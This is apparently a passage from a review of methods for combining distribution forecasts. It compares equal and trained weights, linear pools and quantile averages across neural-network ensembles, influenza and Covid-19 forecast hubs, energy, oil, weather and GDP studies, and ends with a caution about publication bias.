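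*Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* compares the linear pool with quantile averages on twelve benchmark data sets and three types of network. Some of the quantile averages include a shift, a scaling factor or both, estimated on validation data. The combined forecasts come from training the same neural network repeatedly, for example from different random starting points. Equal weights are the natural choice because the trained networks have no lasting differences in quality.

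Combining the networks substantially improved the forecasts. The adjusted quantile averages performed well in various settings and often outperformed the linear pool. This supports the earlier argument for correcting shared faults before estimating separate weights.

### Epidemic forecast hubs

The influenza and Covid-19 hubs provide some of the best evidence on trained weights because many teams submitted forecasts before the outcomes were known, but the results are mixed.

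Training the weights worked well for influenza. In *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* (2019), Reich and colleagues describe a stacked pool of 21 models with weights fitted on past seasons. In the severe 2017/2018 season, the pool scored better on average than every component model and came second in the national forecasting challenge. It also beat a simple average of all the models submitted to the challenge, but that average included models from other teams, so better weights explain at most part of the difference.

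In Covid-19 forecasting, an untrained median was hard to beat. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani ranked the US hub's ensemble first. Ray and colleagues compared combinations over several waves and recommended equal weights unless some teams have a stable record of good performance.

The results for the two diseases probably differ because conditions were more stable for influenza. Influenza forecasters had several broadly similar seasons to learn the weights from. During the pandemic, new variants, changing restrictions and revised models could make the previous month's ranking of models useless.

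### Patterns across the studies

The table compares these results. Percentages in different rows are not directly comparable, because the scores and rivals differ.

| Target and combination | Test data | Result against the best component | Result against equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| British electricity prices, QRA | 8,759 hours in 2025 | CRPS 8% lower | Not reported |
| European weather, equal weights | 90 start dates in seven winters | Better CRPS, but not significantly for temperature | Fitted weights gave no significant gain |
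| Oil prices, optimized weights | 2008 to early 2025, three quantiles | Loss 2% lower at the 10% level, 5% higher at the 90% level | Loss 8% lower at the 10% level, 4% higher at the 90% level |
| US growth, weights that vary by level | 1995–2019, one quarter ahead | Not reported | CRPS 59% lower, but with different components |
| US growth, log-score weights on linear models | 1995–2019, one quarter ahead | Not reported | CRPS 35% lower |
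| US rainfall, stacking by quantile regression | Gauge data from 2001–2015 | Lower loss at most levels | Steadier ranking across levels |
| Neural networks, adjusted quantile average | Twelve data sets | Not comparable, since components are repeated runs | Often better than the linear pool |
| US influenza, stacking | 2017/2018 season | Better than every component on average | Better than an average of a wider set of models |
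| US Covid-19, equally weighted median | Several waves | First among leading models | Trained weights helped only when rankings were stable |

Combining forecasts usually improves on the best component. In the wind-speed experiment, it lowered the squared error by 25%. The oil forecasts are the main exception. When one component is clearly better at a particular level, an equal-weight average loses some accuracy there.

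Combining different kinds of model seems to help more than combining a larger number of similar ones. In the electricity study, removing gas prices from the inputs raised the LSTM's loss by 20% but the forest's by only 2%, while removing wind forecasts hurt the forest about twice as much as the LSTM. The two models apparently relied on different information. Adding LEAR-QRA, which was weaker than both, still lowered the CRPS of their combination by 1.8%. Weak models also improved the pool in the weather study, so a model's own score is a poor guide to how much it can improve a combination.

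More data make good weights easier to estimate, but how much the components differ also matters. The weather study had only 90 start dates and fairly similar components, and fitted weights did not help. The GDP study had about as many cases, but log-score weights on the linear models produced a large gain because some of those models were apparently very poor. The electricity regression had over 4,000 hourly outcomes at its first fit, but they came from only 184 days and so held far less information than 4,000 independent cases. It was also not compared with equal weights, so we can't tell how much the estimated coefficients contributed.

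Components often rank differently at different quantile levels, which supports letting the weights vary by level. The forest was better than the LSTM in the upper tail of electricity prices and worse in the centre. The two oil models also had opposite strengths. But few outcomes are informative about the tails, and the optimized oil weights did worse than equal weights at the 90% level, possibly because of overfitting. Combining the electricity forecasts improved accuracy in the centre as much as in the tails, so the gains are not confined to extremes.

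Weights trained on several past seasons did well for influenza, but trained weights did less well for Covid-19. The oil model that failed in 2020 had performed very well in two earlier collapses, so even a long record gives limited assurance that a model will work in a new kind of event.

These patterns come from a small number of studies, and the published record probably overstates the benefits of combining, because researchers have less reason to write up a combination that fails and journals have less reason to accept it. Published papers can also leave out the results of failed attempts. Le Coz and colleagues, for example, mention that they tried to optimize the weights and failed, but they show no results from that attempt, so a later review could not include it in an average.
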